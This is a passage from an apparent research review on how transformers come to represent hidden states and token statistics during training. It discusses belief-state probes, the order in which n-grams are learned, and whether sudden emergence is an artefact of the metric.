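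Excess loss fell throughout the run, roughly as a power law. Probe error soon settled into a similar steady decline. A power law has the form

$$\text{error} \approx A\,n^{-E},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. Each tenfold increase in $n$ divides the error by the same factor, so the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If $E$ were 0.5, for example, ten times as much training would leave about 32% of the error. The drawn triangles also became sharper as training went on, with finer levels of the fractal appearing later.

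Unlike those in the earlier study, the measurements are close enough together to rule out a large jump between two checkpoints. Farrugia-Roberts smoothed the main curves slightly, over a width of about 12% of the step count, but also published them unsmoothed. The curves are averages over sixteen seeds, with the individual runs drawn behind them.

He says the trends may not be true power laws, because each curve seems to have several stretches with different exponents. He claims only that improvement is smooth and continual, and roughly follows a power law for about the first 30 million steps. That figure comes from a single longer run, in which probe error later rose. He also says he has established only a correlation, and that it isn't clear whether better representations cause better predictions.

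For Mess3, some correlation is built into the process. Let $\hat{p}$ be the network's next-token probabilities and $p$ the ideal ones. Running the emission formula backwards on $\hat{p}$ gives an estimated belief $\hat\eta$ whose error is tied to the excess loss:

$$\sum_k (\hat\eta_k - \eta_k)^2 = \frac{\sum_k (\hat{p}_k - p_k)^2}{0.65875^2} \;\le\; 2.3 \times \text{excess loss}.$$

The inequality is a version of Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, and holds on average over the process. A low excess loss therefore guarantees that the network's output probabilities contain accurate beliefs, whatever its internal computation. The probe result still adds information, because the probe reads the activations linearly, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. But a matching decline in the two curves is weaker evidence here than it would be for the XOR process, where the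 output probabilities don't determine the beliefs.

Farrugia-Roberts notes that compute and the number of unique training sequences both grow with the step count, because the program generates new sequences for every batch. But only 59,049 ten-token sequences are possible, so over 10 million steps with a batch size of 64, a network trains on each one about 10,800 times on average. After the early part of the run, training mostly repeats sequences the network has already trained on, so these curves show the effect of training time but give little evidence about the effect of more varied data.

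Late in training, the excess loss, measured relative to the best possible predictor, sometimes dips below zero. This can happen because that predictor has the lowest loss on average over all sequences, but not on every sample of 1,024. Similarly, predicting 51% heads for a fair coin beats the correct prediction of 50% on a set of tosses that happens to contain 52% heads. The end of the loss curve therefore partly reflects which sequences were in the test batch. A later study could avoid this by computing the expected loss exactly, weighting the loss on each of the 59,049 sequences by the sequence's true probability.

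### Replacing one belief with another

*Beliefs in feedback* comes closer to a causal test, although only on finished networks. The researchers edited the part of the network's activations for one sequence that encodes the belief about one of the two coupled processes, so that it matched the belief from another sequence. They then compared the network's predictions with those of an ideal observer holding the altered belief. In the networks trained on Mess3 and its partner, the edit moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the observer's. An edit halfway between the two beliefs gave predictions close to those for the halfway belief, which a table of memorised answers would be unlikely to produce. The researchers could change one belief without the other because the network kept them in nearly separate parts of the residual stream, an arrangement that *Transformers learn factored representations*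 (2026) also studies.

The edits worked only when the researchers fitted a regression from beliefs to activations, the reverse of an ordinary probe. Ordinary probes sometimes found directions that tracked the belief but had little effect on the output. The method also did much worse with a different partner process. For one such network, editing the Mess3 belief left the predictions farther from the target than no edit, and the researchers don't know why.

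These networks reached the minimum loss within about 1,000 steps, but that low count isn't comparable with the step counts in Farrugia-Roberts's runs, because the optimisers and batch sizes were different. Each step used 25,000 sequences instead of 64, so 1,000 steps involved as many sequences as about 390,000 of his.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Hidden Markov processes with three tokens are very different from natural language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) put a known hidden variable into realistic text. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The direction followed a Markov chain arranged as a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to a neighbour. The text looked ordinary, but Jerpelea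 knew the hidden state behind every token and could calculate an ideal observer's belief about it.

Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone, along with two control networks. One control was trained on text written without any pushing, and the other on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven states, not just to its neighbours.

| Network | Best R² for the ideal belief | Accuracy in naming the current state |
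|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Trained with jumps to any state | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Ideal observer | – | 0.762 |

The network trained on unpushed text had a low R², although its accuracy was above the chance level of 0.125. Most of the main network's score doesn't depend on the ring, because the second control network scored nearly as well on the same documents. Once the variable has stayed in one state for several tokens, that state can be identified from the text alone. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to the main network having learned which states can follow which. The two networks scored the same on the part of each document before the first change of state, which supports this explanation.

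The ring also appeared in the average activations for the eight states. In the main network, a circle with the states in the correct order fitted those averages better than a circle with any of the other 2,519 orders. In both control networks, the correct order did not fit unusually well. The circle explained only 38% of the variation between the main network's averages.

Jerpelea probed only the finished networks, so the study doesn't show when the belief about the planted variable formed, whether it formed before or after the ring, or how the loss was changing at the time. The same method would suit a checkpoint study well, because the program that generated the text can also supply the exact probability of every next token. Those probabilities give a loss floor, which researchers otherwise lack for realistic text. The loss curve alone might still reveal little. Jerpelea estimates that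 each token carries only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the variable (a nat is the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms), so learning to track it would probably change the total loss very slightly.

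## Whether token statistics are learned before hidden structure

In Farrugia-Roberts's drawings of Mess3 beliefs, finer levels of the fractal appeared later. Each finer level depends on one more of the recent tokens, so the network's effective memory may have grown during training. That would fit the common claim that a network trained to predict the next token first matches the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of longer runs, and only later tracks the hidden state of the process that produced the tokens.

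An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ tokens, and an n-gram predictor guesses the next token from the $n-1$ tokens before it. The frequencies it uses can come from the whole training set, or the network can count them within the sequence it is reading. There is good evidence for the order in which networks learn n-grams, but little about when they learn hidden state. Most of the studies compared a network's predictions with frequency tables and did not probe for a hidden state.

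### Markov chains with new rules in every sequence

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. They drew new transition probabilities for every training sequence, so the network had to estimate them from the sequence itself. The best strategy is to count pairs. If token $j$ has followed token $i$ in $c_{ij}$ of the $N_i$ cases so far, and there are $k$ possible tokens, the estimated probability of $j$ after $i$ is

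$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

After the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, a network that only counts single tokens would give 1 a probability of about 3/7, or 0.43, of coming next, because three of the seven tokens are 1s. A network that counts pairs would give it (3+1)/(3+2), or 0.8, because a 1 followed all three earlier 0s.

The loss of a two-layer transformer fell quickly, barely improved for a long stretch, and then fell quickly again to nearly the lowest possible value. During the plateau, the loss matched that of the single-token strategy, and the network's predictions were closer to that strategy than to pair counting. Around the second drop, the predictions switched to pair counting. When the next token depended on the previous two, a larger transformer went through four stages. It first gave all tokens equal probability, then used single tokens, then pairs, and finally triples.

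Learning single-token counts first may delay the learning of pair counts. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that single-token counts carried no information, the network learned pair counting much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original data. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion offer a theoretical reason for such plateaus in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025). For a simplified transformer, they construct weights that implement each shorter n-gram strategy and show that the gradient at those weights approaches zero as the sequences and the weights grow without limit. Training should therefore slow down near these solutions, although this doesn't prove that it must visit them in order.

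The tokens of a Markov chain are its states, so a single chain has no hidden state, but which chain produced a sequence can be hidden. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of chains, each with ten tokens. When the set was large, the network switched abruptly from counting single tokens to counting pairs. When it was small, the network learned to infer which chain had produced the sequence and to apply that chain's memorised probabilities. It first inferred the chain from single-token frequencies, then gradually came to use pairs as well. For sets of intermediate size, the network first learned the general pair-counting method and later switched to recognising the memorised chains.

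The small-set result complicates the claim that networks learn hidden state last. The network inferred a hidden variable from low-order statistics, so it began tracking state while it was still using the simplest statistics.

### Pythia on text with no meaning

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, looked for the same order in Pythia, a family of public language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens in the Pile, the models' training corpus, and used the counts to generate two kinds of artificial text, one where each token appears at its usual frequency regardless of its neighbours and one where each token depends only on the one before it. They measured each checkpoint's loss on both.

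| Training steps | Loss on single-token and pair text |
|---|---|
| Up to about 64–256 | Fell steeply to a low point |
| From there to about 1,024 | Rose |
| After about 1,024 | Fell again, although the smallest models later got worse |

The loss on single-token text reached its low point before the loss on pair text, as the claim predicts. The later rise would be expected if the models began to rely on longer contexts, which are misleading in text without long-range structure. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features eclipsed the early statistics. The second fall seems to come from counting within the sequence, because the 12-billion-parameter model had a lower loss at later positions. It showed this pattern on single-token text by step 1,000 but on pair text only after step 8,000. The loss on text generated from triples and runs of four did not rise in this way,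 although the loss on triples levelled off at about the same time.

Belrose and colleagues also suggest why a network might learn simple statistics first. They expand the loss as a Taylor series around the average input. The terms of order $n$ depend on the average products of $n$ input values and carry a factor of $1/n!$, so the low-order terms should dominate while the weights are still random. For text, they represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. The average of the entry for "the" at one position is then the frequency of "the" at that position, and the average product of that entry and the entry for "dog" at the next position is the frequency of "the dog". They prove that this match between averages and n-gram frequencies holds in general, if n-grams can include tokens that are not next to each other, but their argument about the order of learning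 is only an intuition.

### The same order in three architectures

The pattern isn't specific to transformers. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints, including some from newly trained transformers and from newly trained Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running state from token to token. They recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to about 78,000 words in natural sentences and correlated it with n-gram probabilities from the training corpus, for $n$ from 1 to 5. In every model, the correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on. From step 80 onwards, the newly trained models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more with one another, even across architectures.

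Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's log-probabilities from the word's frequency, its five-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. These three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation early in training, when the models relied most heavily on word frequency. The share explained later fell, most of all in the largest Pythia models, although after the first steps it never dropped below half. In this later phase, the larger models also began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the larger models' predictions then reflected more complex cues, but the study didn't identify those cues, and a world-state representation is only one possibility.

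A high correlation with five-gram probabilities also doesn't mean that a network stores five-gram counts. A reader who understands a sentence will predict many of the same next words as a table of common phrases. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) searches a large set of n-gram rules, some of which skip or ignore tokens, for the one closest to a transformer's prediction in each context. During training, rules that use more context gradually replace simpler ones. In the finished models, the top prediction agreed with that of the n-gram rules in 79% of cases for children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia text. He calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because he chooses each one after seeing the network's prediction.

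### Coarse categories before fine ones

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, appear to report the opposite order, with the most abstract global statistics learned first and local dependencies later. Each of their strings has one token from each of four 40-token categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order, with a filler token at the beginning or end. The categories split into subcategories that constrain each other, so a token from subcategory P11 can only precede one of the ten tokens in Q11.

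One study trained 100 tiny transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and vectors of four numbers, and measured how much probability each network gave to the right groups of tokens. The probability of the whole Q category rose first, then that of the correct half of it, and finally that of the correct quarter. In a separate run, the token vectors had clustered by main category by step 24,000, into halves by step 69,000 and into quarters by step 134,000. At step 15,000, one network's 40 most probable tokens after a P11 token all came from Q but from a mix of its subcategories, even though only ten of them ever follow P11 in training.

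"Global" and "local" here refer to the size of a category, not the length of the context. From a single P token, the network can predict that the next token belongs to Q, and to which half and quarter of Q, so all three levels are pair statistics. The 160 tokens in the main categories are equally common, so learning single-token frequencies barely helps the network. The experiment shows that a network can learn pair statistics from coarse to fine, but it doesn't test whether the network learns pairs before longer sequences.

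The lowest possible loss at each level suggests why the coarse categories came first. There are 170 tokens in all, counting the ten fillers.

| What the network knows about the next token | Candidates | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 170 | 5.14 |
| It is in Q | 40 | 3.69 |
| It is in the right half of Q | 20 | 3.00 |
| It is in the right quarter of Q | 10 | 2.30 |

Learning the main category reduces the loss by 1.45, about twice as much as either later step, and the same rule holds for all 40 P tokens. A network with only four numbers per token may also be poor at separating many subcategories, so larger networks may not show such long gaps between stages. Wang and colleagues did find the same order when they rearranged the M, N and P categories.

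### Five hidden processes in ten dimensions

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, the early simplification concerns the hidden state itself. The researchers ran five hidden processes side by side, three Mess3 and two of another kind called Bloch Walk, whose state also takes three numbers to describe. At each step, every process emitted a sub-token, and the researchers gave each of the 432 possible combinations an arbitrary number, which became the token. The transformer received only those numbers, with nothing to indicate that each token had five parts.

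A network could represent its beliefs about the five processes jointly or separately. A joint belief has $3^5 = 243$ components and takes 242 dimensions, because the probabilities sum to 1. Separate beliefs take only $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions and lose no information when the processes are independent. To see which form the network used, the researchers counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its activations. The count was about 100 at the start of training, fell below 10, and then settled at 11. The joint form would need 135 by the same measure.

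They then made the separate beliefs inadequate by adding noise. With probability $\varepsilon$, a random token replaced the real one, and the network had no direct way to tell which tokens were real. To see why this matters, take two Mess3 processes with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and suppose that the first token indicates A for both. If the token is real, each process is in state 1 with probability 0.85. If it is noise, that probability stays at 1/3. The two explanations are equally likely, so the correct beliefs are

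$$P(\text{one process in state 1}) = \tfrac12(0.85 + 0.333) = 0.592,$$

$$P(\text{both in state 1}) = \tfrac12(0.85^2 + 0.333^2) = 0.417.$$

A network that stored only a separate belief about each process would estimate the chance that both are in state 1 as $0.592^2$, or 0.350. This is too low, because if one process is in state 1, the token was probably real, which makes state 1 more likely for the other process too.

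At every noise level tested, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of steps. With little noise they stayed there, but with more they slowly expanded into further dimensions as the network learned the correlations it had ignored at first. The researchers conclude that transformers are biased towards separate representations, even when these make predictions worse.

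The number of dimensions doesn't show what those early representations contain, though. A network that ignored everything except the latest token would also need no more than ten dimensions, because its beliefs about each process would still vary in at most two. A drop from 100 dimensions to 10 could therefore mean that the network had learned to track five hidden states, or only that it had learned which sub-tokens make up each token. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare the activations with the beliefs of an observer with a short memory.

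### A test with short-memory observers

Mess3 makes this comparison easy. Consider an observer who knows the rules of the process but remembers only the last $k$ tokens, and starts each time from equal probabilities over the three hidden states. With $k=1$, the observer has only three possible beliefs, which are (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after an A and the same numbers in a different order after a B or a C. With $k=2$, there are nine. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* defines a similar approximation that predicts from only the last $k$ tokens.

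| Tokens remembered | Possible beliefs | Average loss on the next token | Variation in exact three-token beliefs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.099 | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.858 | 82% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.813 | 95% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.798 | 100% |

An ordinary probe curve can't show whether token statistics are learned before hidden structure, because encoding the latest token alone would already give a score of 82% (last column). The loss curve wouldn't show this either, because remembering a third token lowers the loss by only 0.015. Gains this small may be one reason Farrugia-Roberts's loss curves look smooth.

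A better test compares sequences that end in the same tokens. An observer that remembers only two tokens has the same belief after every sequence ending in A, B, but the exact beliefs, which depend on the full sequence, differ widely.

| Sequence | Exact belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Belief from the last two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 0.540, 0.423, 0.037 | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 |
| B, A, B | 0.119, 0.860, 0.020 | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 |
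| C, A, B | 0.280, 0.542, 0.178 | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 |

The short-memory belief is the average of the exact beliefs for all sequences that end in the same $k$ tokens, weighted by how often each sequence occurs. Researchers could therefore subtract it from the exact belief and train a new probe at each checkpoint to predict the remainder. For $k=2$, if the activations contained only the last two tokens, this probe would explain none of the remainder on new sequences, even if another probe predicted the exact beliefs accurately. Repeating this for $k=1$, 2, 3 and so on would show whether and how the network's memory grows. If the claim is right, probes should be able to predict the remainder for $k=1$ earlier in training than the remainder for $k=2$.

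The same test would help to interpret the sharpening triangles. Large features would appear before small ones if the network's memory were short at first, but also if it used the whole sequence early in training with a lot of noise. If noise were the cause, the average probe outputs for the sequences A, A, B and B, A, B should differ in the right direction even while the picture is blurred. If the memory were short, the two averages would be the same.

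The test should include only positions with more than $k$ earlier tokens, because the two observers agree at earlier positions. It also needs an untrained baseline, as any probe curve does. The researchers should also compare the network's next-token probabilities with those of each short-memory observer, as Edelman and colleagues did for their strategies, because the activations may contain information that doesn't affect the output.

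The controls in *Beliefs in feedback* are related to this test, but they compare the true belief with shuffled and time-shifted beliefs, not with the beliefs of an observer that remembers only the latest tokens. These controls therefore don't show how far back the network's memory reaches.

Predicting from token statistics becomes harder to distinguish from tracking the hidden state as the statistics cover more tokens. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) uses a proof that, if the tokens carry enough information about the hidden state, the belief computed from a limited number of recent tokens gets closer to the exact belief as that number grows. In Mess3, a good approximation based on the last five or six tokens would be almost impossible to distinguish from exact tracking.

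The random-random-XOR process would separate token statistics from hidden structure more clearly. Shai and colleagues note that its bits have no pairwise correlation, so single tokens and pairs are useless for prediction. Using triples, a network that hasn't inferred where the groups of three begin can predict that the next bit is the XOR of the last two and be right two-thirds of the time, which lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.637. Once it has inferred where the groups begin, it can predict every third bit exactly, and the average loss falls to 0.462. Going from triples to full tracking therefore lowers the loss about three times as much as learning the triples did. A checkpoint study of this process could compare the loss with these levels and probe all the layers together.

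### Whether the two orders conflict

"Low-order first" and "abstract first" describe different aspects of learning. Edelman and colleagues, Belrose and colleagues, and Michaelov and colleagues all varied how many tokens a prediction depends on. Wang and colleagues varied how finely the network divides the possible next tokens, in a setting where the latest token was always enough to make the prediction. A network can learn to use longer contexts over time and, at each length, learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. In the taxi network, for example, the legal moves at an intersection became readable before the intersection's identity.

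The factored experiments partly fit the low-order account. A separate belief about each process leaves out the correlations between processes, just as single-token frequencies leave out the correlations between neighbouring tokens. In both cases the network learns the parts before it learns how they depend on one another. However, the factored representation is more abstract than a frequency table because it concerns hidden processes.

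Most likely, all these results reflect a tendency to learn first whatever simple pattern lowers the loss most. This would also explain the exceptions, since a network can skip a stage when the simpler statistic is useless, as it did in Edelman and colleagues' altered data. But each study used a different measure on different networks, so together they don't show that the early stages are the same event.

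The two accounts predict opposite orders of learning for a process in which the coarse category of the next token depends on a token many steps back, and its place within the category depends on the latest token. The network should learn the fine distinction first if context length sets the order, and the category first if coarseness does. None of these studies trained a network on such a process.

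## Abrupt and gradual formation

The order in which features appear doesn't determine how quickly each one forms. Jin and Rinard called the last phase of their Karel run a phase transition, although the probe scores rose over about a quarter of the run. Whether that rise counts as sudden depends on the measure used.

The onset step and the *width* describe most probe curves well enough. The width is the amount of training between the steps at which the curve has made 10% and 90% of its final gain. If a probe for Othello squares starts at 72% accuracy and ends at 99%, the gain is 27 points, and the width runs from the step where accuracy reaches 74.7% to the step where it reaches 96.3%. A researcher can express the width as a number of steps, as a share of the run, or as the ratio of the later step to the earlier one, and the same curve can look abrupt by one of these measures and gradual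 by another.

### The same curve on different time axes

Suppose a probe's error after $n$ steps is $n^{-0.5}$, a power law that starts at 1. The table shows the curve's width for three run lengths.

| Steps in the run | 10% of the gain at step | 90% of the gain at step | Width as a share of the run | Width as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 28 | 27% | 23 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 84 | 0.8% | 68 |
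| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 98 | 0.01% | 80 |

The Mess3 curves that Farrugia-Roberts measured roughly follow power laws, so it means little to call them abrupt or gradual without naming the axis. On a linear axis, the curve for the longest run drops steeply at the left edge and then stays flat. With both axes logarithmic, the same curve is a straight line with no onset. A researcher could make it look more abrupt on the linear axis by training for longer.

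Logarithmic axes compress late changes instead. *Induction heads* are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. In the example models in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. That window would fill a quarter of a 10-billion-token run but only 2.5% of a 100-billion-token run, while the ratio of its end to its start is 2 in both cases. The window isn't exactly a 10% to 90% width, but 2 is far below the ratios of 23 to 80 in the table, so induction heads formed much more sharply than a power law would predict. I think the ratio is the better test of sharpness for changes well after the start of training.

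### Scores that require every square

If a probe reads 64 squares independently, each with accuracy $a$, it gets the whole board right with probability $a^{64}$. That is about 4% when $a$ is 95%, 53% when it is 99%, and 94% when it is 99.9%. Whole-board accuracy rises from 10% to 90% while per-square accuracy rises only from 96.5% to 99.8%. If per-square accuracy started at 72%, it would have made about seven-eighths of its possible improvement by the time whole-board accuracy reached 10%. Plotting only whole-board accuracy would therefore make the representation seem to form later and more suddenly than it did.

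In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons gave networks the moves of a game and trained them to output the full state after each one. The state consists of 64 squares and 11 further labels for whose turn it is, castling rights, en passant captures and move counters. Because the state was the training target, the results can't show whether learning to predict moves produces a board representation, but they do show how three scores compare on the same predictions. The figures below are for transformers of four sizes after one pass through the training games, tested on 1,280 other games. The fourth column is the label accuracy raised to the power 75, which estimates how often all 75 labels would be correct if errors were independent, though real errors aren't.

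| Parameters (millions) | Labels right (%) | Full states right (%) | Full states if errors were independent (%) | Whole games right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 95.61 | 26.02 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| 7.8 | 99.22 | 67.15 | 56 | 10.62 |
| 18.1 | 99.97 | 98.15 | 98 | 77.19 |
| 36.7 | 99.99 | 99.51 | 99 | 92.19 |

Full-state results improve most between the first two network sizes, and whole-game results improve most between the second and third, where label accuracy rises by less than one point. These comparisons are across network sizes rather than training steps, but the same arithmetic would apply to checkpoints.

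The smallest network gets 26% of full states right, about eight times the 3.4% expected if errors on the 75 labels were independent. Differences in difficulty between labels can't explain the gap. For a given average accuracy, the product of 75 accuracies is largest when they are all equal, so unequal difficulty with independent errors would give less than 3.4%. The errors must therefore cluster in some positions.

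Assuming that label errors are independent can also overestimate full-state accuracy. Walker and Lyons tested their networks on long games of random legal moves. Around the 400th move, counting each player's moves separately, the largest transformer still got 96.04% of labels right. With independent errors it would have gotten 4.8% of full states right, but it got only 0.04%. A few labels that are wrong nearly every time would produce this pattern, since a network that always misses the same three labels gets 96% of labels right but no full states. A checkpoint study therefore has to measure full-state accuracy directly and plot it beside per-label accuracy.

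### Gaps between checkpoints and averages over features

A jump between two neighbouring checkpoints shows only that the change took less time than the gap between them. Checkpoints at 0, 5 and 10 billion tokens would show induction heads appearing in one jump. Checkpoints every 0.25 billion tokens would put about ten points inside the period when the heads form, enough to show whether they formed steadily.

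Averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose accuracy on each of the 64 squares jumps from 72% to 99% in a single step, but at a different time for each square, spread evenly between steps 1,000 and 9,000. Each jump raises the average by only 0.42 points, so the average climbs steadily for 8,000 steps and has a width of about 6,400 steps. Averaging over seeds has the same effect if the runs jump at different times.

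Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes that are hidden in the average loss. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps. When they grouped digits with similar loss curves, the groups matched the digits' positions in the answer, but digits that needed a carried 1 made up at most 51% of any group. They then divided each change in loss among up to 50 directions in the space of the network's weights and grouped the digits separately for each direction. Digits that needed a carried 1 made up 97% of one of the new groups. In about 36% of the new groups, the change began after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. The change began earlier in all of the original groups.

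The formula that Kangaslahti and colleagues use to find the start of a change could also date the onset of a probe curve. For a score $f$ measured at step $t$ and a chosen gap $\Delta$, it picks the step that maximises

$$[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)],$$

which is where the gain over the next $\Delta$ steps most exceeds the gain over the last $\Delta$. The formula needs no threshold, but it returns a step for any curve, however smooth. It can date a change without showing that the change was sudden, so a study would still need to report the width.

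### Is sudden emergence an artefact of the metric?

The best-known argument against sudden emergence concerns differences between small and large models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) disputes claims that abilities appear abruptly and unpredictably as models grow.

1. As models in a family grow, their loss per token falls smoothly, for example as a power law in the number of parameters.
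2. The probability of a correct token is $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests count an answer only if all $L$ of its tokens are right. If errors are independent, the score is $p^L$.
4. For long answers, $p^L$ stays near zero and then climbs steeply, so the score can seem to jump when $p$ does not.

If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with independent probability $p$, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises its exact-match score from 3% to 33% to 77%. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, both all-or-nothing scores, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, small models that had appeared to score zero scored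 above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. The more serious weakness is the first step of their argument, because scaling laws describe the average loss over all kinds of text. That average can change smoothly even when the loss on particular tokens changes suddenly, as the addition experiment shows. They did check the arithmetic tasks directly, but the GPT-3 family had only four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which is too few to rule out a jump between two of them.

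Some of the evidence for real jumps comes from scores without a pass mark. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), one of the criticized papers, had already found jumps on three text-generation tasks under scores that give partial credit. This evidence isn't decisive, because Schaeffer and colleagues include a version of one of those scores, ROUGE, among the metrics that can distort progress. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is closer to a checkpoint study. It tested models partway through training on exam questions and found that accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (a squared error on probabilities) all improved sharply once the training loss fell below a certain value. However, if the loss barely moves for a long stretch of training, an ability that grows steadily during that stretch will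 look sudden when plotted against the loss.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored addition by the largest loss on any one token of the answer, which is a continuous measure, and found that runs with different seeds still fell into separate clusters. This is good evidence that thresholds don't explain everything, but it shows differences between runs, not how quickly any one run changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. None of these tests measured a world-state representation.

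Critics also dispute how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps. One of their analyses divides the range of the models' scores by the median change from one model to the next, and counts a jump only if the result is above 100. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the result is 8.5, far below the cutoff despite an obvious jump. The 92% figure doesn't depend on this formula, because it comes from labels that people assigned by hand.

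*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is also about what a score shows about mastery of the task. A network that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right has not added correctly. Similarly, a board representation with two wrong squares may be useless for choosing a legal move, so the whole-board score can show when the representation became good enough to use, but not how quickly it formed.

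Accuracy on a single square also has a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a hidden score that grows as $a\log s + b$ with scale $s$ and a test that reports only whether it has passed a cutoff $\tau$. Let $s$ be the number of training steps, and let the hidden score be the margin by which a probe favours the correct label in one position. Each position then flips from wrong to right at a single step. If $b$ varies between positions with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the accuracy curve has a width, as a ratio of steps, of

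$$e^{2.56\,\sigma/a}.$$

With $a = 1$, the ratio is 3.6 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and about 170 when $\sigma$ is 2. The network improves at the same rate in both cases, but the improvement looks sudden when the test positions are equally difficult. A probe's cross-entropy loss or codelength avoids this problem because it measures progress on each position before the label flips.

### What an exact theory predicts

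Theory can also predict the shape of the curve. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved the equations of training for a simplified network whose inputs vary in shape and colour. One direction in its activations separates squares from circles among red objects, and another does so among blue ones. They define *abstraction* as the cosine $\alpha$ of the angle between these directions. If $\alpha$ is 1, the directions are parallel and a shape probe trained on red objects should transfer well to blue ones. In Othello-GPT, Nanda's black/white directions on odd and even moves were almost exact opposites, so the cosine between them would be close to −1.

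In this network, $\alpha$ changes during training at the rate

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = (1-\alpha^2)\,r(t),$$

where $r$ is larger when the inputs and targets carry a stronger shape signal. If the starting weights are very small, $r$ is nearly constant at first, and the solution is

$$\alpha(t) = \tanh(\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_0 + rt).$$

If $\alpha_0$ is 0.33 and $r$ is 1, $\alpha$ completes 10% of its rise towards 1 by time 0.08 and 90% by time 1.34. The rise is smooth and starts immediately.

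With noisy targets, $\alpha$ then falls. Let $\nu_x$ be the strength of the part of the input that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the part that depends on shape alone, and let $\nu_y$ be the same ratio for the targets. If $\nu_x\nu_y$ is less than 1, $\alpha$ overshoots and eventually settles at

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

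When $\nu_x$ is 0.5 and $\nu_y$ is 0.08, for example, the final value is 0.67. Smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. The time $\alpha$ spends near 1 grows with the logarithm of one over the starting scale, so the peak could look permanent in a run of limited length. If the peak lasted 100 units of time, the rise would take up about 1% of a linear time axis and look like a jump.

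The overshoot also makes width harder to define. In this example, $\alpha$ gains 0.33 between the start and the end of training but 0.67 between the start and the peak, so a study must state which gain it uses. Yang and colleagues show that a shape probe trained on red objects and tested on blue ones has an error of approximately $\Phi(-k\alpha)$, where $k$ measures how far apart the two shapes are relative to the noise. If $k$ stayed at 2, the error would fall from 25% to 2% and then rise to 9%. A fresh probe trained on both colours might not show the late rise.

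Clean labels for each concept make $\nu_y$ zero and remove the fall. In next-token prediction the targets are noisier, because each is a single draw from a distribution, so the theory allows an overshoot there. But it assumes a linear network, two concepts with symmetrical data, and output weights that are always optimal. Yang and colleagues found across 20 seeds that smaller starting weights gave a higher peak in small image-recognition networks that break these assumptions. They tested language models only after training, and did not study networks trained on game moves. The equation for $r$ also implies that concepts with stronger signals align faster. If the same is true of board squares, a curve averaged over all 64 would be wider than the curve for a typical square.

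## Loss plateaus and loss drops

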